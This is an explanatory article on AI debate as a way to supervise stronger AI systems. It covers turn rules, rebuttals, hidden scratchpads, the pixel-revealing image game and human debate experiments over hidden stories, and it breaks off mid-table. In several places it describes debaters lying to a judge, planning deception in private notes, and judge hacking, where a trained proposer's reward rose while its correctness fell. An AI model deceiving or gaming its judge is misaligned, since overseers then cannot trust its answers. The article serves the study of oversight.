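# Turn structure, rebuttals and hidden reasoning in AI debate protocols

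## What a debate protocol is and which of its rules can be varied

AI debate is a method for supervising artificial intelligence. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue about a question in front of a judge, who is a person or a weaker AI model and knows less about the question than they do. The judge names a winner, and people use the verdict to settle the question or to train the debaters. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018).

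The proposal addresses the problem of grading answers that are hard to judge. Developers train language models (the systems behind chatbots) partly by scoring their answers and making high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. This works as long as the grader can tell a good answer from a bad one. A grader who cannot follow an answer ends up rewarding whatever looks right. Judging answers is getting harder. After OpenAI released a set of AI-written mathematical proofs in October 2026, Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, observed that most of the papers were hard to read even for experts, and that only some came with a version a computer could check.

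One remedy is to have a second AI system point out flaws in the first one's answer. But the second system may invent a flaw, and the grader may be no better at judging the criticism than the answer. Debate therefore lets the first system reply to the criticism, the second respond to that reply, and so on.

### The 2018 game and its central assumption

In the simplest version of the game, both debaters see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and the judge reads the exchange and picks the winner. The game is zero-sum, meaning that whatever one debater gains, the other loses.

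Debate depends on the claim by Irving and colleagues that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." A liar has to defend a false story at every point the opponent might attack, while the opponent needs to find only one flaw. If the claim holds, a debater's best way to win is to tell the truth. More precisely, the hope is that both debaters are truthful in every Nash equilibrium of the game, meaning every pair of strategies in which neither debater can do better by changing only their own.

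The 2018 paper treats the claim as something to test and gives several ways it could fail. A judge may already believe the lie and refuse to change their mind. The dispute may come down to a step the judge still cannot follow. Some truths rest on many weak pieces of evidence, with no single decisive point for the debaters to argue over. A much stronger debater might tell lies that a weaker opponent cannot expose. Later work found a harder case, in which both debaters know that an argument contains a flaw but neither can find it.

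Some of these failures would be easy to notice. If the judge's opinion still swings with every new speech at the end of the debate, the method isn't working, and an experimenter can check this by asking the judge's opinion after each turn. A confidently wrong judge is much harder to spot, at least on questions where nobody knows the right answer.

### A short debate, turn by turn

In an invented example, the question is how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 2 or by 3. The judge can add, and can test whether one number divides another, but has no time to go through all hundred. One debater, the proposer, has to offer a solution, and the other, the critic, has to assess it. All three see the question.

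The proposer first writes notes that no one else ever sees. It writes that 50 of the numbers are even, 33 are multiples of three, and the total is 83. It adds that some numbers might be on both lists, and that the judge probably won't think of this. The proposer then writes a speech, which the critic and the judge both read, arguing that the answer is 83 because 50 and 33 make 83.

The critic writes notes hidden from the other two. It tries a few small numbers, finds that 6 is on both lists, and works out that there are sixteen multiples of 6 up to 100. In a short speech, it says that the proposer counted 6 and every other multiple of 6 twice, and that the true answer is 67. The proposer replies that a number divisible by both 2 and 3 meets both conditions, so it should be counted under each.

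The judge checks the number 6 and finds that it is on both lists, even though it is only one number, so the solution is wrong and the critic wins. The judge didn't have to count to a hundred or confirm that 67 is right.

### The rules a designer can change

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) defines a debate protocol as the rules of the debate together with the rewards. By the paper's standard, a protocol succeeds if the debater who answers the questions gets almost all of them right in every equilibrium of the game the protocol creates. Nearly every rule in the divisibility debate could have been different.

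**Number of turns.** A turn is one speech by one participant, and a round is one turn from each debater. The example has three turns. If it had stopped after the first, the judge would have seen only a neat calculation and might well have accepted it. A protocol in which one AI argues to the judge with no opponent is called consultancy. Researchers use it as the standard comparison for debate because it shows what the opponent adds. Consultancy can also run for several rounds. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), the judge questions the consultant before deciding.

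**Order of speaking.** The example is sequential because the critic read the solution before replying. In a simultaneous round, neither debater sees the other's current speech. Two debaters answering the divisibility question at the same time would have announced 83 and 67, and the double counting would have come up only in the next round, if there was one. Simultaneous speaking removes the advantage of the last word, but Irving and colleagues thought it might also make the game noisier or harder to learn. They suggested two other ways to offset that advantage: holding the debate twice with the order swapped, which doubles the judge's reading, or giving one side a handicap, as in the board game Go.

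A **rebuttal** is a turn meant to answer what the opponent has already said. The proposer's second speech was a rebuttal that defended a wrong solution. If the solution had been right and the critic had made up an error, the same turn would have been the honest side's only chance to say so. Under the 2018 rules, a debater can win by showing that one of the opponent's arguments is flawed, even if the others go unanswered. People used to competitive debating may find this odd, but without this rule a debater could make a large number of claims and the exchange would have to cover them all.

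**Length limit.** The original proposal called for short statements, partly for security. A manipulative system has less room to influence a judge in one sentence than in a page, and the opponent gets a chance to point out the attempt. But explaining a subtle error may take more words than the limit allows. Adding a rebuttal also adds text, so if the judge then does better, the improvement may come from the reply or simply from the extra length.

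**Sides can be assigned or chosen.** A debater with an assigned side has to defend it whether or not it would have picked it. In the 2018 proposal, debaters choose their own answers and may even choose the same one, so nobody has to lie. Experimenters assign sides anyway because it guarantees a disagreement with a known wrong side, which makes it easy to see whether the correct side wins. Kenton and colleagues also studied a halfway version they call open debate, where one debater argues for the answer it would have given anyway and the other gets the opposite. In proposer and critic debates, the proposer can write any solution it likes, but if the critic earns more only when the proposer loses, the critic in effect has an assigned side, even when the solution is perfect.

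**Hidden reasoning.** The private notes in the example represent a scratchpad, or chain of thought, which is text in which a model works through a problem before answering. Keeping this text private lets a debater plan unseen, including planning a deception. Irving and colleagues suggested instead letting each debater see the other's activations (the numbers inside the network as it computes) from earlier turns. They thought this would make deliberate lies trivial to discover, though not necessarily to refute in front of the judge. In the example, a critic with access to the proposer's notes would have found the double counting without doing any arithmetic.

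The judge's instructions also matter. A judge looking for the most useful true statement should mark down a correct answer with sloppy reasoning. In the training experiments for *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) told the judge to consider only whether the final answer was correct. Under that instruction, a critic who finds a gap in the reasoning has proved little, because the answer may still be correct.

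### Why more turns should help, in theory

The main theoretical reason to care about turns comes from computational complexity, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by how much time or memory they take to solve. Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a computer program, H, which reads a question q and whatever the debaters have written and returns yes or no. H has to be fast, which in complexity theory means that its running time is polynomial, growing no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as the square or the cube. The debaters can have unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues asked what H can decide correctly with their help.

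| Turns before the verdict | Condition for "yes" | Class | In plain words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | H(q) | P | A fast judge can work out the answer alone |
| 1 | some x makes H(q, x) true | NP | A fast judge can check a "yes" once someone supplies the evidence |
| 2 | some x makes H(q, x, y) true for every y | Σ₂P | There is evidence for "yes" that survives every possible objection |
| n, a fixed number | "some" and "every" alternate n times | ΣₙP | Evidence, objections, answers to the objections, and so on to depth n |
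| polynomially many | "some" and "every" alternate as often as needed | PSPACE | A computer with a modest amount of memory can find the answer, however long it takes |

The step from P to NP is the difference between finding an answer and checking one. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) illustrates this with Sudoku, where filling in the grid can be painstaking but checking a finished one takes seconds. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post by the theorist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, gives the larger example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Nobody knows a method much faster than trying all the groups, but if a debater names 300 such users in a single speech, the judge only has to look up 44,850 pairs.

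A slightly different question is whether the largest such group has exactly 300 members. A list of 300 names doesn't settle this, because a group of 301 may exist. The proposer therefore names 300 mutual friends, and a critic tries to name 301. If the proposer is right, any list the critic offers contains two people who aren't friends, and the judge can find them. A good enough critic will name a larger group if one exists. This is the pattern "some x, for every y" in the third row of the table, and the judge checks a single critique instead of searching through every possible objection.

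With many turns, the debaters can split up a calculation far too large for the judge. One of the 2018 paper's examples is counting prime numbers. Suppose the proposer says that there are 78,500 primes below a million, when there are 78,498. The proposer must also say how many lie below 500,000, which fixes a figure for the upper half. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half is wrong, and the critic says which. The proposer splits that half in two, the critic picks again, and after about twenty splits they are arguing about a single number. The judge only has to test whether that number is prime and check some addition along the way.

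The full reason for an answer is a tree of claims and replies, and such a debate follows only one branch of it. A short debate can therefore settle a large question, but it matters where the debate stops. In another of the paper's examples, two debaters discuss where someone should go on holiday. The first says Alaska, and the second says Bali, which sounds warmer. The first points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. The second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge would pick Bali after two turns, Alaska after three and Bali again after four. The 2018 game lets the exchange run until neither side can say anything more that would change the judge's mind. A protocol with a fixed number of turns can end the debate just before a reply that would have changed it.

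The result for PSPACE is a theorem, but it assumes that the critic plays optimally, always finding the larger group or the wrong half if there is one, and that the judge applies the final test without error. People and language models don't meet either assumption, and Irving and colleagues called these arguments "analogies only". The gaps between the complexity classes are also partly conjecture. Most computer scientists think that NP contains problems outside P, but as of December 2026 nobody has proved it.

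Later theory has loosened the assumption that debaters have unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) describes protocols in which the debater arguing for the correct answer can expect the larger payoff even with limited computing time. These protocols cover a narrower range of problems, and the debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form people could judge. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) proved that the judge needs to look at only a tiny part of the transcript. For a calculation of about a million elementary steps, 23 bits (single yes-or-no symbols) are enough. The judge may therefore need to read very little of a long debate, provided the debaters can be relied on to point to the right place.

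None of this predicts how an extra turn will affect a fallible judge listening to mediocre debaters. A debater can make the decisive correction in that turn or add another persuasive mistake.

### Helping a judge and training a debater

People can hold a debate when they need an answer, to help the judge reach a better verdict, without changing the debaters. They can also use the verdicts to train the debaters, as the 2018 proposal suggested. Once a system has learned to give answers that would survive a debate, its users can take the answer without holding the debate.

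Much of the early evidence comes from models that had not been trained to debate. Kenton and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that the theory guarantees accurate supervision only once training has converged, and that experiments without training are a proxy. Best-of-N sampling is a somewhat closer proxy. The experimenter draws several speeches or solutions from the same model and keeps the one the judge scores highest, which imitates the optimization pressure of training without changing the model.

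Training uses reinforcement learning. A model produces many attempts at a task, each attempt gets a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make attempts like the higher-reward ones more likely. If the task has an answer key, a program can compare the final answer with the correct one and give a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. This is called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR). Many tasks, such as summarising a long document or planning research, have no answer key, so the reward has to come from a judge. When the judge is a model, the method is usually called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). In the 2026 experiments, Kenton and colleagues asked a judge model for eight separate votes on each debate. If six favoured the proposer, the proposer received 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

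Debate training usually works by self-play, with copies of one model on both sides. This keeps the opponents evenly matched and makes the task harder as the model improves. However, training can also cycle between strategies. Irving and colleagues imagined two debaters that learn to be honest and then, with no lies left to catch, forget how to catch them. The first debater to go back to lying would then win.

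### Judge accuracy and proposer accuracy

When debaters choose their own answers, both judge accuracy and proposer accuracy are worth measuring. Judge accuracy is how often the judge's verdict is correct, and proposer accuracy is how often the proposer's own solution is correct, whatever the judge decides. When debaters are assigned sides between two answers, only judge accuracy is very informative, because the debaters did not choose what to defend.

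Proposer accuracy and judge accuracy can move in opposite directions. Suppose a proposer solves 60 out of 100 problems. The judge accepts 50 of the 60 correct solutions and rejects 30 of the 40 wrong ones, giving 80 correct verdicts. Training then makes the critic harsh and persuasive, while the proposer improves and solves 80. The critic now persuades the judge to reject more solutions, so the judge accepts only 32 of the 80 correct ones and rejects 19 of the 20 wrong ones. Proposer accuracy has risen from 60% to 80%, and judge accuracy has fallen from 80% to 51%.

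If a correct solution wins 40% of the time and a wrong one 5% of the time, training still rewards the proposer more often for being right. The proposer therefore keeps learning to be right, even though the judge rejects most of its correct work. Conversely, even when a judge catches every mistake and so has perfect accuracy, the proposer may keep making the same mistakes.

Someone who wants to rely on verdicts needs judge accuracy, while someone who plans to train a system and then use its answers without any debate cares mostly about proposer accuracy. Even in the second case, a judge who is often wrong is a poor basis for further training.

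The reward can't replace either number, because it measures how often the judge was convinced. A debater can raise it by exploiting the judge's errors or biases instead of by being right, which is known as judge hacking. When Kenton and colleagues trained a proposer with no critic, its reward kept rising while the share of its solutions that were correct fell. They could detect this because they had an answer key, which they kept out of the training. The tasks for which people most want debate have no answer key, so researchers would have seen only the rising reward.

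## The image game: how many reveals a judge needs

The first test of debate used pictures, because the language models of 2018 couldn't argue usefully. Irving and colleagues took images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and hid them from the judge, a small neural network. The two debaters saw the whole digit but could only reveal single pixels to the judge. The debaters therefore knew more than the judge without having to be cleverer.

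### How the game works

Irving and colleagues first trained the judge to recognise digits from six pixels, picked at random from the pen strokes. It got 59.4% of the digits right, compared with 10% for guessing. A second judge, trained on four pixels, got 48.2%. They did not train either judge further.

In the debate, one player argues for the true digit and the other for a false one. They announce their labels and take turns revealing one stroke pixel each, until the judge has seen four or six in total. The judge gives every digit a score, and the player whose label has the higher score wins. In an example game from Irving and colleagues, the digit is a 5 and the liar calls it a 6. The liar reveals pixels along the curve at the bottom, which would also fit a 6. The honest player reveals pixels in the top right corner, where most 6s have no stroke, and the judge chooses 5.

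Both players chose their moves with Monte Carlo tree search rather than a trained model. The search tries out many continuations of a game (here 10,000 per move) and concentrates on the promising ones. It could query the judge without limit, so the results approximate what very strong debaters would achieve with this particular judge.

The table gives judge accuracy, which in the debates is simply how often the honest player won.

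| Pixels shown | Random pixels, no debate | First to move | Liar commits to a label | Liar doesn't commit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | honest player | 83.8% | 51.0% |
| 4 | | liar | 86.7% | 68.4% |
| 4 | | average | 85.2% | 59.7% |
| 6 | 59.4% | honest player | 87.4% | 67.4% |
| 6 | | liar | 90.4% | 81.5% |
| 6 | | average | 88.9% | 74.4% |

### Committing to a label mattered more than two extra pixels

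With committed labels, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 48.2% to 85.2% on four pixels and from 59.4% to 88.9% on six. The two extra pixels added less than four points to accuracy in committed debates. Commitment added about 25 points with four pixels and 14 with six, so the judge was clearly more accurate after a committed debate over four pixels than after an uncommitted one over six.

When the liar did not have to commit to a digit, it won if the judge chose any wrong one, and the honest player had two or three pixels to rule out nine alternatives. With commitment, the honest player knew which alternative to attack. The liar could still choose any false label, because the experimenters played a separate game for each of the nine and counted the image as lost if the liar won any of them. But the honest player could pick different pixels in each game.

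Commitment also exaggerates debate's advantage over random pixels, because it leaves the judge only two digits to choose between, while a judge looking at random pixels had to choose among ten. The uncommitted games are a fairer comparison, and their gain with six pixels is 15 points instead of almost 30. With four pixels, an honest player who had to move first did hardly better than random pixel selection (51.0% against 48.2%).

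Moving second helped the honest player by 14 to 17 points without commitment and by about 3 with it. Some of this advantage may come from the search rather than the rules. When researchers re-ran the game in 2019 with searches of different strengths, the second player had a huge advantage among weak players and very little among strong ones, though they tested the strongest players on only 100 images. They suspected that the second player did better because its search had to look fewer moves ahead.

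### Why pixels make a clean test of a turn limit

In the image game, unlike a debate in words, every turn is the same size and everything in it is true. A debater can mislead the judge only by choosing which pixels to reveal, so changing the number of turns changes only the amount of evidence. Irving and colleagues attribute the honest player's advantage to the image probably containing more pixels that convincingly show the truth than that convincingly support a lie.

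Players could reveal only inked pixels, so an honest player could not show a blank spot where an 8 would have had ink. Most successful lies therefore claimed that the digit was an 8 or a 9. A 5 passed easily for an 8, and a 4 for a 9.

Kovařík and Carey (2019) analysed such games in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*. In their model, the world is a list of features. On each turn a debater truthfully reveals one feature, and the judge updates its beliefs by the rules of probability. A debate of N rounds has 2N reveals. If the answer depends on at most N features, N rounds are always enough, because the honest debater could reveal all of them alone. If it depends on N + 1 features, the outcome can be as wrong as possible.

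Suppose there are four switches, each equally likely to be on or off, and the question is whether an odd number of them are on. Three rounds give six reveals, but an opponent who wants to keep the judge in doubt can spend all three of its turns on irrelevant facts. The honest debater can then show only three switches, and with the fourth hidden, the judge is still at fifty-fifty. For a question like this, a designer has to count only the honest debater's turns.

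Some questions also favor the liar. To prove that every item on a long list is in order, the honest side must show them all, while the liar only has to avoid showing any. A debater can also stall with true statements by revealing a fact that looks like a serious problem, so that the opponent has to spend one or more turns revealing facts that explain it away. If the turns run out first, the judge keeps the wrong impression.

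Digits are easier than this because the evidence is spread over many pixels, and one hidden pixel rarely reverses the answer. Kovařík and Carey showed that when pieces of evidence are independent given the answer, the order of speaking doesn't matter and each side presents its strongest points. If both sides lead with those points, the judge can stop early, once the losing side has nothing left that could change the verdict.

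They also suggest testing a debate by swapping the order of speakers. If good debaters can greatly change the judge's final belief just by swapping places, the debate is probably not tracking the truth. The 2018 results fit this, since the uncommitted games had both the larger gap between first and second player and the lower accuracy.

Like the 2018 judge, the judge in this theory treats the evidence as if nobody had selected it. A judge who knew that a liar had picked the pixels along the bottom curve could have given them less weight.

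### Debate against consultancy

Random pixels are also a fairly easy baseline to beat. In August 2026, a repeat of the experiment compared debate with consultancy, with the same number of reveals for each. It used digits, pictures of clothing and small colour photographs. Each set also came in a "whitened" version, with the simplest statistical differences between the classes removed.

The experimenters cut each image into 36 cells, and the judge saw four of them. In consultancy, the proposer named a label and then chose all four cells. In debate, it named a label and chose two cells, and a critic chose the other two to lower the judge's score for that label. The proposer saw the whole image, but its goal was to name whichever label the judge would end up scoring highest. Proposer accuracy therefore measures how often the judge's scoring made the true label the best one to name.

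The experimenters also varied how hard the players optimised, using quantilizers. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) designed these as a safer alternative to systems that always take the highest-scoring action. A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as those a person might take, and picks at random from the top few per cent. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), choosing from the top 10% is guaranteed to have an expected cost at most ten times that of the trusted distribution, and choosing from the top 1% at most a hundred times.

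Four cells out of 36 make 58,905 possible views of an image. A quantilized consultant ranks these by how well they support its label and shows the judge one from the top of the ranking. If "the top" means a single view, the consultant is optimising as hard as it can. If it means the whole list, the consultant isn't selecting evidence at all, and it names the label that the judge scores highest on average over every view. (Best-of-N tests on code and proofs adjust the same pressure by changing N.)

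The first results are for a frozen judge trained on random views as in 2018. The table shows proposer accuracy, except in the first column, which gives the judge's accuracy on a single random view. The consultancy and debate results are at full optimisation.

| Images | One random view | Average over all views | Consultancy | Debate, four turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 60.6% | 93.5% | 90.4% | 95.3% |
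| Digits, whitened | 58.0% | 94.7% | 72.0% | 93.3% |
| Clothing | 66.7% | 79.4% | 72.6% | 79.6% |
| Clothing, whitened | 55.6% | 72.5% | 50.6% | 73.6% |
| Photographs | 39.3% | 49.1% | 40.9% | 47.8% |
| Photographs, whitened | 31.0% | 44.4% | 31.5% | 40.3% |

Consultancy got worse on all six sets, by 3 to 23 points, as the consultant optimised harder. Debate stayed close to where it started. At full optimisation strength, debate beat consultancy on every set, by as much as 23 points on the whitened clothing.

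But debate hardly improved on the average over all views, a baseline that needs no debaters. Even at the best level of optimisation for each image set, debate's lead was under three points, and on four of the six sets it was under one point. Dividing the four reveals into four turns instead of two changed proposer accuracy by at most about a third of a point.

A consultant that can search 58,905 views will find the few odd ones on which the judge is confidently wrong. This is judge hacking using only real cells. A critic who controls half the cells can block most of those views. On this evidence, the critic mainly stopped the proposer from exploiting the judge and added little information of its own.

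### When the judge learns the game

If that explanation is right, an opponent should matter less once the judge is hard to exploit. The experimenters tested this by training a separate judge for each protocol. In each game, the players searched for their best moves against the current judge, which then learned from the true label. The players could try the same number of plays per image in every protocol.

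Debate's advantage over consultancy disappeared when the judge could see the proposer's label. On the digits, consultancy reached 94.4% and two-turn debate between 93.3% and 94.1%, depending on the scoring rule. On the whitened clothing, consultancy reached 75.5% and debate about 75% to 76%. These judges had learned mostly to believe the proposer. This worked because training penalised a judge for accepting a false label that the cells could have exposed, so the proposer usually did best by naming the true label.

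With trained judges, four-turn debate did clearly worse than two-turn debate, by about 5 points on the digits and 8 to 10 on the whitened clothing. The experimenters had no clear explanation. The search may be partly responsible. A player in the four-turn game considered only six randomly drawn cells at each turn, and the gap between two and four turns was tiny in the frozen-judge games, where the search was complete. These results therefore don't show that more turns are harmful.

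The judge's accuracy also depended on when the critic committed to a label. Under one rule, the critic named its label right after the proposer and could choose the same one, which it often did. When they matched, neither player had anything to gain from showing useful cells. A judge who couldn't see the labels scored about 58% under this rule, slightly below its result on random views. In the 2018 game, the liar had to pick a false label, so the players couldn't choose the same one. Letting the critic wait to name its label until all the cells were visible brought the judge back to 88% with two turns and 81% with four.

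Here the critic didn't help a judge who understood the game, although in theory a critic who can point to the decisive objection should help even that judge. But the experiment used small networks and simple images, where even a random view is informative. Four random lines from a book would seldom answer a question about its plot, and averaging over many such samples might not help much.

Training the judge also took thousands of images with known labels. The frozen judge is probably closer to the intended uses of debate, where the correct answers aren't known. A critic that only limits judge hacking would still be useful there, because a developer usually can't tell how much optimisation against a judge is possible before consultancy starts to fail.

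### What pixels cannot show about words

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research agenda from the same year as the original game, lists as an open question whether truth keeps its advantage once statements are no longer easy to check. The image game can't settle this question because its rules guarantee that every revealed pixel is accurate, and most sentences have no such guarantee.

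Arguments can also supply reasoning that the judge would otherwise have to do. The judge in the image game lacks evidence, whereas a judge reading a long proof may have all the evidence and still be unable to follow it. The 2026 experimenters tried a minimal substitute for arguments by letting players attach to each cell a yes-or-no signal whose meaning was not fixed beforehand. Accuracy barely changed. The players mostly used the signals to repeat the proposer's label, which the judge already knew.

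Kovařík and Carey thought it critical to debate's success that a debater can make a large claim in words and then be held to it, but they left this out of their model. Irving and colleagues tried it informally with people arguing over whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog. Players could say anything, true or false, but could reveal only one pixel each. An honest player might say that a certain spot is the cat's green eye. The liar answers that it is a blade of grass, and the honest player points out that grass would continue above and below it. Eventually they disagree about the colour of a particular pixel, and the honest player reveals it. The honest side usually won.

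The method depends on reducing the dispute to a disagreement about the colour of a single pixel. In another informal game, the players sincerely disagreed about whether a drawing showed a cat or a dog. They could agree on the colour of every pixel in the pointed ears and still disagree about which animal it was.

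## Debates between people over a hidden text

In a debate about a story the judge can't see in full, debaters reveal quotations, much as they reveal pixels in a debate about an image. The judge knows that the quoted words appear in the story, but the debaters choose which words to show and can say anything about what they mean. Researchers at New York University ran three such experiments in 2022 and 2023, with human judges and mostly human debaters. In the two from 2022, arguments didn't make the judges more accurate. In the 2023 experiment, judges were ten percentage points more accurate with debate than with consultancy.

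### A story the judge hasn't read

All three experiments took their questions from *QuALITY*, a reading-comprehension test by Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021). The texts are up to about 6,000 words long, and most are old science fiction stories. The people who wrote the multiple-choice questions read the whole text first. To identify hard questions, the researchers gave five other people 45 seconds per question, with the text on screen for 40 of those seconds. About half the questions counted as hard, meaning that most of these people got them wrong while readers with unlimited time got them right. When new readers with unlimited time voted on a sample of the hard questions, the majority was right 89.1% of the time.

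The debate experiments kept two answers to each question, the correct one and a tempting wrong one. A judge who had read the story would hardly need debaters, so the experimenters limited the judge's access to it. Bowman (2022) explained in *A Small Negative Result on Debate* that reading time stood in for expertise. A debater who has spent twenty minutes on the story knows things the judge doesn't. Obscure fiction suits this because the judge can't know the answer from elsewhere.

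### One speech each, then a counter-argument

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), 14 experienced freelance writers argued for assigned answers. Each argument could have up to 500 characters, plus one to three quotations from the story. Writers earned a bonus whenever a judge picked their answer, and five times as much for a wrong answer, which is harder to defend.

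The judges were 194 online workers who had 90 seconds with the arguments, the quotations and the full story, so this was not strictly a hidden-text setting. In two comparison conditions, judges saw the story with only the quotations, or the story alone. On the largest group of questions, they were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with quotations added, and 71.7% with both quotations and arguments. The order was the same in the two smaller groups, so the quotations helped but adding the arguments didn't. Judges also leaned slightly towards whichever side had written more.

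Parrish and colleagues suspected that the arguments failed because the two writers had worked independently, so neither pointed out flaws in the other's case. Christiano, who proposed debate with two others in 2018, commented under Bowman's post that he strongly suspected debates with more turns could handle these questions. Bowman thought a judge's carelessness would matter less with more turns, especially if the judge could influence the debate.

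The group added a turn in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022). Ten new writers wrote counter-arguments to the earlier arguments. Sixteen judges, selected for their accuracy in a pilot, gave one verdict after the earlier arguments and another after the counter-arguments. They had up to five minutes for each verdict, again with the full story available, and could abstain.

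With the arguments, the judges were right 72.8% of the time at first and 72.2% after the counter-arguments. With only the quotations, they were right 74.8% of the time at both points. The experimenters then changed the pay so that judges would earn more on average by abstaining unless they were at least 75% sure. Accuracy rose by about four points between the two verdicts, but it rose almost as much for judges who saw no arguments. None of these conditions made a statistically significant difference to accuracy when judges didn't abstain.

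Poor writing doesn't explain the result. In a sample the researchers rated, counter-arguments for correct answers averaged 7.9 out of 10 and those for wrong answers 7.1, and at least 85% on each side clearly responded to the opposing argument. But each side got a counter-argument that nobody had to answer, so a false claim in that last turn went unchallenged unless the judge caught it. The judges also had up to ten minutes with a story that takes about twenty minutes to read, so they could look for the answer themselves.

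Some of the questions may also be poorly suited to debate. Parrish and colleagues noticed that questions about things like a story's mood could have two defensible answers, one merely better than the other. Beth Barnes, who had tried debates about short stories, commented on Bowman's post that people often can't say what in a text gave them a certain impression, so they can't defend that impression in a debate.

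### Letting the judge decide when to stop

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), the experimenters hid the story from the judge completely. Of the 19 participants, 12 were undergraduates on the university's debate team, and most of the rest were members of the research team. Participants took turns debating and judging, but nobody judged two questions about the same story. In 91% of debates, the judge initially gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55%.

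The debaters wrote their opening speeches simultaneously and took turns in later rounds. Each speech could have up to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotations. The software highlighted quotations so that the judge knew they were word for word. Between rounds, the judge gave a probability for each answer, asked questions or made comments, and decided whether to continue.

In pilots, the debaters decided between themselves when to end the debate. They often stopped too early, because the honest debater overestimated how strong their case looked to someone who hadn't read the story. Judges also had basic confusions that nobody cleared up.

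To keep judges from asking for the whole story piece by piece, Michael and colleagues charged them for each extra round. The judge's score was

S = log₂(p) − 0.05t,

where p is the probability the judge finally gave to the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. Before any charge, a judge who is certain and right scores 0, one who stays at 50% scores −1, and one who gave the correct answer only 10% scores −3.3. Over many debates, judges do best under this rule by reporting what they really believe. The debaters paid no charge, because a debater who expected to lose could then have gained by losing quickly.

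Suppose a judge is 80% sure of an answer, and such judgements are right 80% of the time. The expected score for stopping is 0.8 × log₂(0.8) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2), or about −0.72. The judge thinks another round will either raise the 80% to 95% or cut it to 50%. The rise must be twice as likely as the fall for the two outcomes to average 80%. The expected score is −0.29 at 95% and −1 at 50%, so the weighted average is −0.52. Subtracting the 0.05 penalty for the round leaves −0.57, which is still better than −0.72, so the judge should ask for another round. If the judge instead expects to end up at either 85% or 75%, the round improves the expected score by only about 0.01, which is less than the penalty, so the judge should stop.

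The experimenters deliberately set a low penalty for each round. For a judge at 90% confidence, a round that raised this to 92% would make up for the penalty. Judges still often stopped too early, and Michael and colleagues suggest that they were also avoiding the time and effort of another round, which the formula did not include.

### Debate against consultancy

In consultancy, the assigned answer was wrong half the time. A consultant could write and quote twice as much per round as a debater, so the judge could receive as much text as in a debate. The judge could question the consultant and decided when to stop. The experimenters also ran both protocols with GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, in place of the human debaters and consultants.

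| | Verdicts | Judge accuracy | Average rounds | Characters quoted per round | Average judge score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, people | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | 362 | −0.89 |
| Consultancy, people | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | 402 | −1.24 |
| Debate, GPT-4 | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | 127 | −1.20 |
| Consultancy, GPT-4 | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | 169 | −1.16 |

Human debates took about two thirds as many rounds as human consultancies. Judges read only slightly less, roughly 3,600 characters against 4,000, because consultants wrote less per round. In every condition except human debate, the average judge would have scored better by reporting 50% at the start and leaving. In human consultancy, the penalty for rounds accounts for at most 0.2 of the average score of −1.24, and most of the rest comes from judges who were confident and wrong.

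The evidence for the ten-point gap between human debate and human consultancy is not very strong. The p-value was 0.04, meaning that a gap at least this large would occur about 4% of the time if the protocols were equally good. It rose to 0.049 when the researchers allowed for differences between judges. Debates also started in February 2023 but consultancies not until June, when the participants had plenty of practice at debate but none at consultancy.

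Michael and colleagues picked one question to show how the protocols could differ. In a spy story, a Russian agent called Pashkov sells weapons to two Cubans, and the judge must decide whether Pashkov wanted to use them as scapegoats or to make trouble for the Americans. After one round of debate, the judge was 70% sure of the second answer, which is wrong. The honest debater then quoted a passage in which Pashkov plants an invoice from the Cubans in a stolen car. After three rounds, the judge was 99% sure of the right answer. Another judge questioned a consultant defending the wrong answer. When the judge asked for evidence on the other side, the consultant mentioned that the Cubans had been arrested but left out their claim that a "fat little Russian" had framed them. After eleven rounds, this judge chose the wrong answer with 60% confidence.

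### Where the judges went wrong

The researchers labelled all the wrong verdicts, about 24 in human debate and 25 in human consultancy, and an error could have more than one label. In 52% of the consultancy errors, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. The most common label in debate, applied to 46% of errors, was that the honest debater had not presented important evidence. In 38% of the debate errors, the judge had missed a clear argument from the honest side.

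A quarter of the debate errors came from judges who stopped after one round, before either debater could answer the other. Another 8% came from judges who changed their minds and stopped immediately. Michael and colleagues propose requiring at least one more round in both cases. The rule seems sensible, but they labelled only the wrong verdicts. Without knowing how many correct verdicts also came after one round, we cannot tell how risky early stopping was or how much the rule would help.

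### Why the 2023 experiment came out differently

| | One turn (2022) | Two turns (2022) | Judge decides (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeches per side | 1 | 2 | 2.7 on average |
| Debaters | freelance writers | freelance writers | mostly student debaters |
| Judge can ask questions | no | no | yes |
| Genuine quotations | yes | yes | yes |
| Judge can open the story | for 90 seconds | for 5 minutes per verdict | no |
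| Compared with | the same quotations without arguments | the same quotations without arguments | consultancy |

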